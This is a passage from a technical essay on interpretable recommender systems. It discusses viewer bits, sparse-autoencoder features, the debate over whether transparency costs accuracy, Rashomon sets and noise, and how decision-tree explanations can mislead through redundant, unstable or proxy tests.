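Eight bits can distinguish 256 kinds of viewer, as many as a tree with 256 leaves. If such a tree stored a separate average for every film at every leaf, it would need about 4.5 million numbers for the Netflix films, many of them based on few ratings. The model with eight bits needs about 142,000 weights, and every viewer with a given bit helps determine a film's weight for that bit. This avoids the shortage of data at the leaves without making the model harder to read. But the effects of the bits can only add up, so the model can't raise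 a film's predicted rating only for viewers who have both of two bits, as a tree easily could.

To find the bits, Deyo and Elser gave every rating its own copy of the viewer's bits and the film's weights. One step makes the smallest change to each copy that brings its prediction within half a star of the actual rating. It also rounds a further copy of each viewer's bits to 0 or 1. The other step averages the copies so that they agree. The algorithm combines the two steps over 1,000 rounds and keeps the solution with the lowest error. When the bits started at random points between 0 and 1, they quickly settled at whichever end was nearer, so Deyo and Elser started them all below one half.

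They fitted the bits to a small set of films on which a model that predicts each film's average rating does worst. With eight bits, 148 such films worked as well as 644. They then calculated the weights for all 17,770 films from the bits by ordinary least squares. A reader with the ratings and the bits could repeat this calculation, but could not recalculate the leaf values of a meta tree in this way. With a single bit, a film's weight is the average amount by which viewers with that bit rated it above the baseline. A reader could also check a viewer's eight bits by trying all 256 combinations on that person's ratings.

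Deyo and Elser tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 bits. Each doubling lowered the RMSE by about 0.01, or about 0.05 in total. The last doubling gives a reader 16 more bits to interpret. With 16 to 32 bits, the error on the whole dataset fell below 0.856, the score of the prize-winning entry.

That comparison favours the bits, because the winners were scored on hidden ratings, whereas the model's weights had been fitted to the data as a whole. On the probe set, which Netflix had marked out for contestants to check their predictions, the model's error was several percent higher, close to the 0.90 to 0.92 that an older type of neural network achieved with 100 to 1,000 features. Deyo and Elser point out that the probe set contains more recent ratings and that their model ignores dates. They were also more concerned with compressing the data than with predicting new ratings. Sixteen bits take up two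 bytes per viewer, while a vector of 100 factors would usually take 400.

The bits have no names until somebody looks at the films with extreme weights. Deyo and Elser suggested names for two of the eight:

| Suggested name | Films with high weights | Films with low weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Not a young male" | *My Big Fat Greek Wedding*, *Miss Congeniality*, *Two Weeks Notice* | *Fight Club*, *Gone in 60 Seconds*, *Con Air* |
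| "Does not like quirkiness" | *Miss Congeniality*, *The Wedding Planner*, *Pearl Harbor* | *Lost in Translation*, *Punch-Drunk Love*, *The Royal Tenenbaums* |

The second name is well supported. Koren and colleagues found a similar division in their latent factors, and several of the same quirky films appear in the interview trees, so the division probably comes from the ratings rather than from one type of model. The first name is a guess about viewers based on a list of films, and Deyo and Elser did not compare it with any viewer's age or sex. If the name were right, the ten films with the lowest weights should be films for young men, but they include *Dirty Dancing*, a romance.

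The names also make the two bits sound more separate than they are. The two bits share six of their ten highest-weighted films, and all six are comedies with romantic plots or female leads. Deyo and Elser call the names subjective and note that another run of the algorithm can produce different bits, some of which mix the old ones.

### Features inside an opaque recommender

A sparse autoencoder leaves the opaque recommender in place and rewrites its latent vectors in a form that people may be able to read. Spišák and colleagues trained a second network to express each user's vector of 1,024 numbers with only a few of 8,192 features. In one common version, the network keeps the 16 strongest features, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds an approximation of the original vector from those 16. Like the shadow models of Datta and colleagues, the result approximates a finished recommender, but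 that recommender can use the rebuilt vector to produce recommendations.

Spišák and colleagues trained 288 sparse autoencoders on vectors from ELSA and MultVAE, using film ratings from MovieLens and the song data. With 32 active features per user, ELSA's film recommendations kept 94% of their original NDCG, or 97% with a training loss better suited to ELSA's vectors. With eight active features, they kept 87%. MultVAE's vectors were much harder to rebuild without losing accuracy.

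The researchers steer recommendations by scaling a user's active features to add up to 1, shrinking them slightly, and giving the freed share to a chosen feature. If a user's three active features have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, giving 15% to a "love story" feature changes them to 0.425, 0.255 and 0.17, with 0.15 for "love story". For a user who liked classic Hollywood films, this adjustment added *Titanic* to the recommendations, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the user's existing taste.

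The names came from tags that MovieLens users attached to films. For each feature, the researchers looked for tags common among the films that activate it and uncommon elsewhere. One feature matched "hannibal lecter", "anthony hopkins" and "fbi", which makes sense because the same films carry all three tags. Another was the best match for "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi", probably because the first *Star Wars* film dominates all three.

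A feature that seems to match its name may not work as the name suggests. MultVAE's features scored best in the study on one measure of how narrowly tags and features matched. But when the researchers boosted the feature that best represented each tag, steering worked for ELSA and failed completely for MultVAE, because many tags were matched to the same feature. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag only partly solved the problem.

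Amplifying a feature can also shift recommendations in the expected direction, but only very slightly. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, a language model linked six of 50 features in a fashion recommender to women's products. Amplifying all six by 50% raised the share of women's products in the recommendations from 53% to 54%.

Steering worked better in a model that predicts the next film from the order in which people watched earlier ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) could smoothly raise or lower a genre's share of the recommendations, and moderate changes usually lowered NDCG by less than 10%. But the features matched the genres only loosely. The correlation between a genre and its best feature was 0.71 for horror but only 0.29 for crime, and it averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the model's original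 coordinates.

Features can seem to match genres more closely when a study checks only the items that activate them most strongly. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, all of the top 50 films for a "comedy" feature were comedies, though fewer than half of the top films for an "animation" feature were animated. Checking only the top films doesn't show how many comedies the feature misses. In the model that Klenitskiy and colleagues studied, the best comedy feature was active for only 55% of comedies.

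A stricter test is whether a name predicts when the feature will be active. In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model name each feature from five examples, then use the name to judge ten new cases, half of which activated the feature. A name passed if the model judged at least eight cases correctly. For matrix factorization on MovieLens 1M, 138 of 1,019 names passed, compared with about 56 expected from random guessing. The recommender's original latent factors did worse, with only two of 64 names passing. Three experts later gave a sample of names an average of 3.89 out of 4 for relevance, but they saw only names that had already passed.

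Experiments on language models give another reason for caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders with parts forced to stay at or near random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced the data fairly well. The fourth, which Spišák and colleagues preferred, recovered 43%. Nobody has yet reported the random comparison for recommenders, so it is unclear how many of their nameable features partly random autoencoders would also produce.

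### Comparison with trees

| Design | What a reader can see | Where the names come from | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard meta trees | One user's tests and predicted ratings | Film attributes chosen before training | RMSE 0.970 on MovieLens 100K |
| Logical rules | The rules that hold and what each adds | Titles of the films | NDCG 0.358 on MovieLens 100K |
| Viewer bits | A viewer's bits and each film's weights | Researchers, after training | RMSE below 0.856 on data that includes the fitted ratings |
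| Sparse autoencoder on ELSA | A user's active features | User tags, after training | 94% to 97% of ELSA's NDCG |

The rules and bits show that a readable model can combine several pieces of evidence about a person without dividing its data at every step. The problems with names arise because somebody has to interpret a bit or an extracted feature afterwards, whereas a genre test in a tree and a film title in a rule have fixed meanings. Latent factors also need interpreting, so replacing them with fewer or sparser features makes interpretation easier but doesn't remove the need for it.

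The accuracy figures don't show which design is best. Even the two from MovieLens 100K can't be compared, because one is for predicting ratings and the other is for ranking. In their ranking test, Pan and colleagues count every rating as a positive interaction, including one star. If a user hated a film, a rating predictor should give it a low score, but a model does better on the ranking test by putting it near the top of the list.

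The choice of task also limits what a reader can discover. The logical rules do not use the ratings themselves, so a contrarian and an enthusiast who had watched the same films would satisfy the same rules and get identical recommendations. The rules therefore could not have revealed the contrarians behind Shulman and Wolf's reverse trees.

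## Does transparency cost accuracy?

Shulman and Wolf expected readable models to be somewhat less accurate, and their hard trees made larger errors than the best opaque recommenders. Pan and colleagues tested logical rules, which are also readable, and these scored slightly higher than three opaque methods. Both results are possible because requiring a model to be readable affects its error in more than one way.

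### What a restriction does to error

Requiring a model to be readable removes some models from consideration. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models that a training procedure could choose, and let $\mathcal{H}_I$ be the ones among them that people can read. If $\hat R(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on the training data, then

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} \hat R(h) \;\ge\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \hat R(h)$$

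Every readable model also belongs to the larger set of models, so restricting the choice to readable models can never improve the best fit to the training data.

Restricting the set of allowed models can raise or lower error on new data. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, divide this error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the allowed set, and estimation error, which is the extra error from picking a model using a limited sample. A restriction can't lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns.

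In this invented example, estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases, as it does in standard theoretical bounds:

| | Approximation error | Total error, 1,000 cases | Total error, 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible models | 10% | 10 + 8 = 18% | 10 + 0.8 = 10.8% |
| Readable models | 12% | 12 + 2 = 14% | 12 + 0.2 = 12.2% |

With 1,000 cases, the readable model is more accurate by 4 points. With 100,000, it is less accurate by 1.4 points.

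Similarly, on MovieLens 100K, a single tree for all users beat the more flexible trees grown from each user's own ratings, despite its high approximation error.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as arising only when none of the accurate models is readable. In that case, someone who uses a readable model anyway gives up some accuracy.

A readable model may also exist but be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three lists of conditions that holds when a case meets every condition on at least one list. Such a rule is easy to read, but under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can reliably learn one from data. A fast algorithm can learn a much longer formula that covers the same rules. If a researcher's search fails, readable models will look inaccurate even though an accurate one exists.

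### Breiman's dilemma

In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called the supposed conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He contrasted statisticians who try to model how their data arose with researchers who judge an algorithm by its predictions. He preferred the second approach but thought it usually required complex models. Breiman, who had helped create CART, the standard method of growing decision trees, gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, as Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

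Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed with Breiman in a published comment. On one dataset, all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. A readable scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also asked whether it would be fair to judge readable models by comparing CART, from 1984, with deep learning from 2018.

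### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that more transparent models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and test results. She argues that complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones on such data.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three rules learned by an algorithm called CORELS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

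This is weaker evidence against complex models than it seems. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm. The comparison shows only that a long questionnaire did no better than three rules, so the best complex model might still do better. However, Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning and readable models predicted re-arrest about equally well.

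A longer questionnaire also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. These mistakes affect a short set of rules much less, but they wouldn't show up in a test on carefully checked data.

A 2018 credit-scoring contest provides a more direct comparison. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but readable models were just as accurate on the contest data. One of them won a prize. It was an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds the contributions up. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes generalized additive models, in which each contribution can follow any curve. For example, the predicted risk could fall steeply between the ages of 20 and 40 and then level off.

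Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure this benefit.

In her 2025 essay, Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off because he was thinking of linear models and CART trees. A linear model has to change its prediction by the same amount for every extra year of age, and CART doesn't search for the best whole tree. She argues that additive models and optimised trees can be much more accurate and still fit on a sheet of paper.

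John (2025) replies in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that such models may be less interpretable than people think, because different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. Suppose two features always have the same value $x$ and the correct prediction is $2x$. The model could give each feature a contribution of $x$, or give one $3x$ and the other $-x$. Both versions are equally accurate, but a reader would conclude from the second that one feature lowers the prediction.

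Rudin's argument is mainly about high-stakes decisions. She considers a rule against using an opaque model for some of these decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts online advertising among low-stakes uses, and recommending films is probably another. The case for such a rule is therefore weaker for film recommenders, but the stakes don't affect whether readable models are less accurate.

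### The rule about asthma

The best-known argument for reading a model comes from a pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues (2015), which Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. The model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The researchers inspected it and worked out that these patients had been treated more aggressively, which had reduced their death rate.

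Suppose 10% of ordinary patients die. With ordinary treatment, 15% of patients with asthma would die, but intensive treatment reduces this to 5%. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a 5% risk of death for them. If doctors then use the predictions to decide who can safely go home, they will send home the people most at risk without intensive treatment.

A test on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients among them had received the same intensive treatment. Removing the rule would make the model look less accurate on that test, even though the model would be safer to use.

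The asthma rule shows that a small loss in test accuracy can be worth accepting, but the study doesn't show that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones. Dziugaite and colleagues list it among works that support the trade-off, and quote its statement that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility".

### Many good models

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often predict almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that if there are many good models, at least one of them is probably readable.

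Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) made this precise in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a chosen tolerance $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat R(h) \le \hat R(\hat h) + \theta \,\}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the model with the lowest training error. If its error is 20% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains all models with an error of up to 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models that belong to the set.

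In one of their examples, 1% of 100,000 models are good. If 526 of the models are simple and they are a random sample of the whole, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.5%. If 0.1% of the models are good, that chance rises to 59%, and there would have to be more than 5,000 simple models for at least one to be almost certainly good.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models at random. Their more realistic version of the argument requires every complex model to have a simple one close to it. This may not hold if all the readable models share a limitation. For example, if none of them can distinguish two films that a user would rate very differently, having thousands of them doesn't help.

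*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests why good models are often so numerous. Noise, the randomness that remains in the outcome even when all the features are known, makes a model's errors more variable, so models that fit the training data well do worse on new data. Analysts notice this during validation and switch to a simpler type, where a larger share of the models are good.

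A small example shows how noise brings models closer together. Suppose the task is to predict whether people like a film. Model A is wrong about 10% of people and model B about 12%. If a random 20% of the recorded answers are wrong, the models' measured errors become

$$0.10 \times 0.8 + 0.90 \times 0.2 = 26\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.12 \times 0.8 + 0.88 \times 0.2 = 27.2\%$$

The difference between them has fallen from 2 points to 1.2. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, this brings B into the Rashomon set. The difference is also harder to measure now, because the standard error of each score in a test with 400 people rises from 1.5 to 2.2 points.

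Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of CART trees. The best depth fell as the noise increased. They also counted all the good trees of limited size for 12 datasets, and on average the number rose with the noise.

Under this argument, transparency could still reduce accuracy where there is little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a complicated function that determines every label exactly. Rudin puts image recognition in this category, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that very complex networks dominate there.

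### What the benchmarks show

An early comparison supports the view that complex models add little. The statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020).

Whether 90% is close enough depends on the task. On the Netflix data, a model that closed 90% of the gap between predicting the overall average and the grand prize target would have an RMSE of about 0.884. The remaining 0.027 is more than a quarter of the improvement Netflix required for the prize.

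Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They included no opaque models, so their results show only how much the choice of readable model matters. Most of the methods performed about equally well on tasks with two classes, but there was a clear order for predicting numbers. The explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model, did best, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Ordinary decision trees were in the lowest group, along with linear models.

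Predicting a rating is a task of this kind. A tree with eight leaves can produce only eight different predictions, while an additive model can follow a smooth curve. Tree recommenders may therefore lose some accuracy because they use a tree, and another readable model might avoid that loss.

Better optimisation doesn't seem to solve this problem. Billa and colleagues compared ordinary trees with GOSDT's whole-tree search and found them about equally accurate, with the ordinary trees slightly ahead. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but took about a hundred times as long to train. This is hard to reconcile with Rudin's suggestion that CART's shortcuts explain the B Breiman gave trees for prediction. GOSDT had a better average rank than CART in tests by Zhuang and colleagues, but those trees had only two levels. Billa and colleagues also limited the ordinary trees to six levels, so neither study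 shows what optimisation could do for large trees.

Billa and colleagues cite *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* by Kruschel and colleagues for a comparison with opaque models. The paper concentrates on additive models. Billa and colleagues consider it strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but note that it leaves out other kinds of readable model.

Two newer systems come close to the accuracy of opaque models by making only part of the calculation readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) introduced KernelICL, which takes a large network trained to make predictions from tables and replaces its final step with a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. The user can therefore see how much each training case counted. KernelICL's accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of TabICL, an opaque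 network of the same kind. However, the weights depend on which cases the network places close together, and the user can't see why it places them that way. The networks that generate meta decision trees leave a similar gap in the explanation.

*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable features. The network was more accurate than standard readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched all the opaque baselines on two of them. On a third, it did worse than TabR, an opaque network, although the two scores came from different training procedures.

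### Noise in ratings

People who rate the same film twice often give it different scores, an inconsistency that Amatriain and colleagues studied in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. Hawat and colleagues call the resulting limit on recommenders' accuracy a "magic barrier". To reduce this noise, some filters ask people to rate items again.

We can estimate the barrier by having people rate the same items twice. Suppose the root-mean-square difference between their first and second ratings is 0.85 stars. If both ratings contain the same amount of independent noise, each has noise of 0.85/√2, or about 0.60 stars. Even a model that predicted everyone's settled opinion exactly would then have an RMSE of about 0.60.

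By Rudin's argument, such noisy data should suit simple models. But noise affects squared error differently from the share of wrong answers. If the noise is random, it adds the same amount to the squared error of every model:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{distance from settled opinions})^2 + (\text{noise})^2$$

With noise of 0.60 stars, SVD++'s RMSE of 0.932 on MovieLens 100K means that its predictions are typically about 0.71 stars from users' settled opinions. For the hard meta trees, with an RMSE of 0.970, the distance is about 0.76. Noise therefore reduces the gap between the two methods from 0.049 stars to the measured 0.038.

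The theory of Rashomon sets supports the same conclusion. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that for linear models fitted by least squares, the size of the set depends on the features, not on the values being predicted. Adding noise to the ratings would therefore not enlarge the set for a given tolerance. The 2023 study's result for squared error is about noise in the features, and most of its other results are about the share of wrong answers.

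### How rating tables differ

Noise can still favour simple models by making complex ones harder to learn, but this depends on the amount of data. The main term in the bound that Semenova and colleagues use is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors and $n$ is the number of cases, so four times as much data offsets four times as much variance.

Suppose one group of viewers likes a film 0.1 stars more than another feature of the model would predict, and individual ratings vary by about one star. With 50 ratings from the group, the standard error is 0.14 stars, too large to distinguish the difference from chance. The difference becomes clear with 5,000 ratings, which reduce the standard error to 0.014. The Netflix data have over 100 million ratings, enough to detect many small effects that a simple model would leave out.

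Individual users still have little data, and some have only 20 ratings. Matrix factorization suits a dataset with many users but few ratings from each, because each user needs only a short vector and thousands of people's ratings help determine the vectors of popular films. A tree grown from one user's ratings can't use other people's ratings in this way.

Rating tables also lack the meaningful features that Rudin's claim depends on. A row in a medical table contains a patient's age and test results, but a rating comes with little more than the identities of a user and a film. A model has to learn from the ratings what the film has in common with others, much as image-recognition networks learn their own features from pixels. Genres and release years are meaningful, but they leave out much of what makes people like a film.

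Results from small tabular datasets are a poor guide to how much accuracy a recommender loses by being readable. The ratings a recommender learns from are noisy but numerous, and much of the useful information in them doesn't correspond to any named feature.

### Differences in tuning

An accuracy gap can also appear because researchers tuned one method more carefully than another. The researchers who introduced IGANN, an additive method, found that it could predict better than explainable boosting machines, which are also additive. Billa and colleagues later found that the boosting machines often predicted better. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's settings, which prevented the boosting machines from using any combinations of features.

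Poor tuning also distorts comparisons between recommenders, as Rendle and colleagues argue in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*. In Shulman and Wolf's study, it could have skewed the results in either direction. They used scores on the test data to choose the depth of the simpler trees, which gave those trees an advantage over the meta trees. They also fixed the meta trees' main settings early and report that other settings would sometimes have been more accurate.

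On the other hand, the SVD and SVD++ implementations came from a standard software package, and SVD++ had a higher RMSE than SVD on Jester (4.198 compared with 4.073), which is odd because it uses more information. It may have overfitted, or its settings may not have suited the data. If better settings would also have improved SVD++ on the film data, the meta trees are further behind it there than the published results suggest.

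### Where the meta trees lose accuracy

Three features of the hard meta trees could explain why they are less accurate than SVD++. Each film follows a single path, each test uses a single feature, and the features include only film attributes and two summaries of other people's ratings. Shulman and Wolf tested several variants of their method on MovieLens 100K, with these RMSEs:

| Variant | Soft routing | Hard routing |
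|---|---|---|
| Standard meta trees | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| Tests not reduced to one feature after training | 0.948 | 0.974 |
| No penalty for mixing features | 0.953 | 0.988 |
| Only one feature per test during training | 0.958 | 1.024 |
| Hard routing during training | 0.969 | 0.973 |
| Fixed sharpness of the tests | 0.950 | 1.317 |

The clearest loss of accuracy comes from single-path (hard) routing, which accounts for about 60% of the gap with SVD++ on MovieLens 100K. On MovieLens 1M, switching from soft to hard routing raises the RMSE from 0.876 to 0.916, which is almost three quarters of the gap.

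How much accuracy is lost in converting soft trees to hard ones depends on how the trees are trained. The networks normally learn how sharp each test should be, so many tests can come close to a yes-or-no decision before the conversion. When Shulman and Wolf fixed the sharpness, the soft trees lost little accuracy, but the RMSE of the hard trees rose to 1.317, apparently because the predictions had depended on blending the values of several leaves, which hard routing prevents.

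Training with hard routing from the start reduced the hard trees' RMSE on Jester from 4.131 to 4.077, which removed about 40% of the error that hard routing had added. It didn't help on MovieLens 100K, where the RMSE was 0.973 instead of 0.970. Some of the added error on Jester therefore came from the training method, and better methods might reduce it further.

Reducing each test to a single feature did not reduce accuracy, partly because the penalty had already led the networks to put most of the weight on one feature. The RMSE fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.970 for hard trees. None of the variants let the networks mix features freely during training and then kept the mixed tests, so the experiments don't show how accurate such trees could be. The penalty was a better way to get single-feature tests than allowing only one feature from the start, which raised the hard trees' RMSE to 1.024.

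Tree size doesn't seem to explain much either. Shulman and Wolf varied the depth of the trees and found that it made little difference to the method.

None of the variants changed the inputs, even though the inputs limit accuracy however the model is trained. Suppose two films have the same genres, year, average rating and number of ratings, and a user would give one of them 5 stars and the other 3. Any model that uses only these features has to predict the same rating for both, and its best prediction, 4, is off by one star for each film. Matrix factorization can distinguish the films because different people liked them.

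The soft trees show roughly how much the inputs could limit accuracy. They use the same inputs as the hard trees, and their RMSE is only 0.015 higher than SVD++'s on both MovieLens 100K and MovieLens 1M. The best possible model with these inputs must do at least as well, so the inputs alone can account for at most 0.015 of any gap to SVD++ on these tests. For GC-MC, the most accurate method in the study, the limit is 0.042 on MovieLens 100K and 0.044 on MovieLens 1M.

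These are upper limits, and the accuracy lost because of the inputs could be much smaller. Giving an opaque network the same film features and comparing it with the soft trees would measure that loss. Shulman and Wolf included boosted trees, an opaque combination of many trees, which scored 0.976 on MovieLens 100K and 0.933 on MovieLens 1M. A single readable tree for all users scored 0.995 and 0.935. If both methods had the same features, giving up readability gained almost nothing on the larger dataset. But neither method built a separate model for each user, so the comparison doesn't show how well an opaque personal model could do.

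A tree can use richer inputs and still be readable. The item trees of 1998 tested whether a person had watched *Friends*. That test is as easy to understand as a test of genre, and it can carry information about taste that no genre label contains. Similarly, a personal tree could test a film's average rating among people who liked *Titanic*. This test would also be easy to understand, and it would distinguish between films with the same overall average.

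## When a readable tree misleads its reader

A test of a film's average rating among people who liked *Titanic* is easy to understand on its own. But readers usually want to learn more from a tree than what each test means. They may want to know why a film was recommended, what someone's taste is like, or whether the system is fair. They can understand every test and still be wrong about any of these.

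### Tests that make no difference

This invented tree asks about genre first, then asks the same second question on both branches:

| Action film? | Average above 3.7? | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| No | No | 3 |

A well-rated action film follows the first route. An explanation that lists the whole route gives two reasons for the 4 stars, the genre and the high average. But well-rated films of every other genre also get 4 stars, so only the average matters here. Where genre does make a difference, this tree gives action films the lower rating, yet the explanation might lead the user to conclude that the system has identified them as an action fan.

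Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if some of its conditions aren't needed to guarantee its prediction. They replace the path with a minimal reason, a set of its conditions that guarantees the prediction whatever the case's other features are, but would no longer do so if any condition were removed.

Their algorithm takes the features on the path one at a time, ignoring each one and following every branch that then becomes possible. If any of those branches leads to a different prediction, the feature goes back in; otherwise it stays out. In the example, ignoring genre opens both branches of the top test, but both lead to 4, so genre stays out. Ignoring the average as well would open the routes to 2 and 3, so the average goes back in, and the minimal reason is "average above 3.7".

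Redundant paths are common. When Izza and colleagues grew trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, an average of 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one program and 46.9% with the other. They also list 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, each with at least one redundant path. In a deep tree grown on thyroid data, one path was 40 steps long, but its minimal reasons contained only five or six features. Removing the redundancy took well under a second per tree on average.

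Between 55% and 75% of the paths were still redundant in published trees from algorithms designed to find optimal sparse trees. Testing the average first would fix the invented tree, because well-rated films would then need no second test. But some patterns cause redundancy in any order. In a tree for Pan and colleagues' OR rule about four films, the longest successful route is "not the first, not the second, not the third, but the fourth", although the fourth film alone is a sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues prove that with $m$ alternatives, every tree that represents such a rule exactly has a path with $m$ conditions where one would be enough.

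A path can also have several minimal reasons. One ten-step path in their experiments had 39, so somebody still has to decide which one to show.

These results are for trees that predict classes, where many leaves share the same prediction. A meta tree's leaf values come from a neural network and will rarely be identical, so few of its paths would be redundant in the strict sense. But users often care more about whether the system recommends a film than about the exact rating it predicts. If it recommends everything with a prediction of at least 4 stars, and two leaves hold 4.1 and 4.2, the test that separates them doesn't affect which films it recommends. The same algorithm can find such tests if each leaf is first relabelled "recommended" or "not recommended".

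*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) cites this work as evidence that the interpretability of decision trees is a misconception. That seems too strong. Readers are mistaken if they treat every test on a path as a reason, but a path with redundant tests still describes the computation accurately, and an algorithm can find a minimal reason quickly and exactly.

### Trees that change with the data

A small change in the data can produce a different tree. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) lists instability as a typical weakness of rule-based models, including trees.

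The tree grown earlier from six invented ratings is an extreme case. Its top test was whether a film came out before 1990. Suppose the user had never rated film A, from 1979. The 1990 split would then leave film B alone in a leaf, which breaks the rule that every leaf must hold at least two films. Genre becomes the best test, and the new tree predicts 3.67 for comedies and 1.5 for everything else, so the user now seems to love comedies rather than old films. The prediction for a drama from 1985 falls from 4.5 to 1.5.

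Removing each film in turn gives these results:

| Film removed | Best first test |
|---|---|
| A | Comedy or not |
| B | Released by 1995 or later |
| C | Released by 1995 or later |
| D | Before 1990 or later |
| E | Before 1990 or later |
| F | Tie between the 1990 test and comedy |

The original test is clearly the best in only two of the six cases. Anyone with the ratings can run this check. A test that keeps disappearing is weak evidence about the user.

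Shulman and Wolf ran a similar test in which they removed random ratings. They compared the new trees with the originals in three ways and averaged the results over ten random draws. The strictest measure required the same feature at every node. The second required the same set of features, in any order. The third was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features the two trees share by the number that appear in either. If one tree tests average rating, year and adventure, and the other tests average rating, year and comedy, they share two of four features and the index is 0.5.

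The meta trees did far better than trees grown from one user's ratings on all three measures, though Shulman and Wolf published the results only as charts. They had expected this because the networks learn from other users and work from an average of the embeddings of a user's ratings. With 50 ratings, each contributes only a fiftieth of that average. An ordinary tree algorithm lacks this protection, so when two tests score almost equally, a single film's rating can determine which one it chooses.

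All three measures ignore thresholds and leaf values, so a tree whose test changed from "average above 3.7" to "average above 2.9" would count as identical.

A stable tree can also be wrong. A method that gave everybody the same tree would get a perfect score on all three measures and reveal nothing about any individual user. The meta trees of some users with few ratings come close to this, because they test only the average rating. Random removal also leaves any selection bias in the record, so the viewer who watches old films only when friends praise them would still appear to love old films.

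### Features that stand in for others

Readers can also draw wrong conclusions from what a tree leaves out. For example, a user might rate 20 films, ten of them action films. Nine of the action films and one drama are popular, with more than 100 ratings each. The user gives these ten films 4 stars and the other ten 2 stars. A test of popularity separates the ratings perfectly, so the tree needs no other test and does not include genre.

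Genre would have sorted 18 of the 20 films the same way. The tree uses popularity instead because of the other two, an obscure action film that the user disliked and a popular drama that they liked. If those two were exceptions and the user really loves action films, the tree will wrongly reject every obscure action film. The absence of genre from the tree doesn't show that genre is unimportant to the user, or even that the predictions are unrelated to genre, since popularity is correlated with genre in these films.

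Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu in a linear model, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. This is probably because vulnerable people are more often vaccinated, so when the model omits those features, vaccination is partly a proxy for vulnerability.

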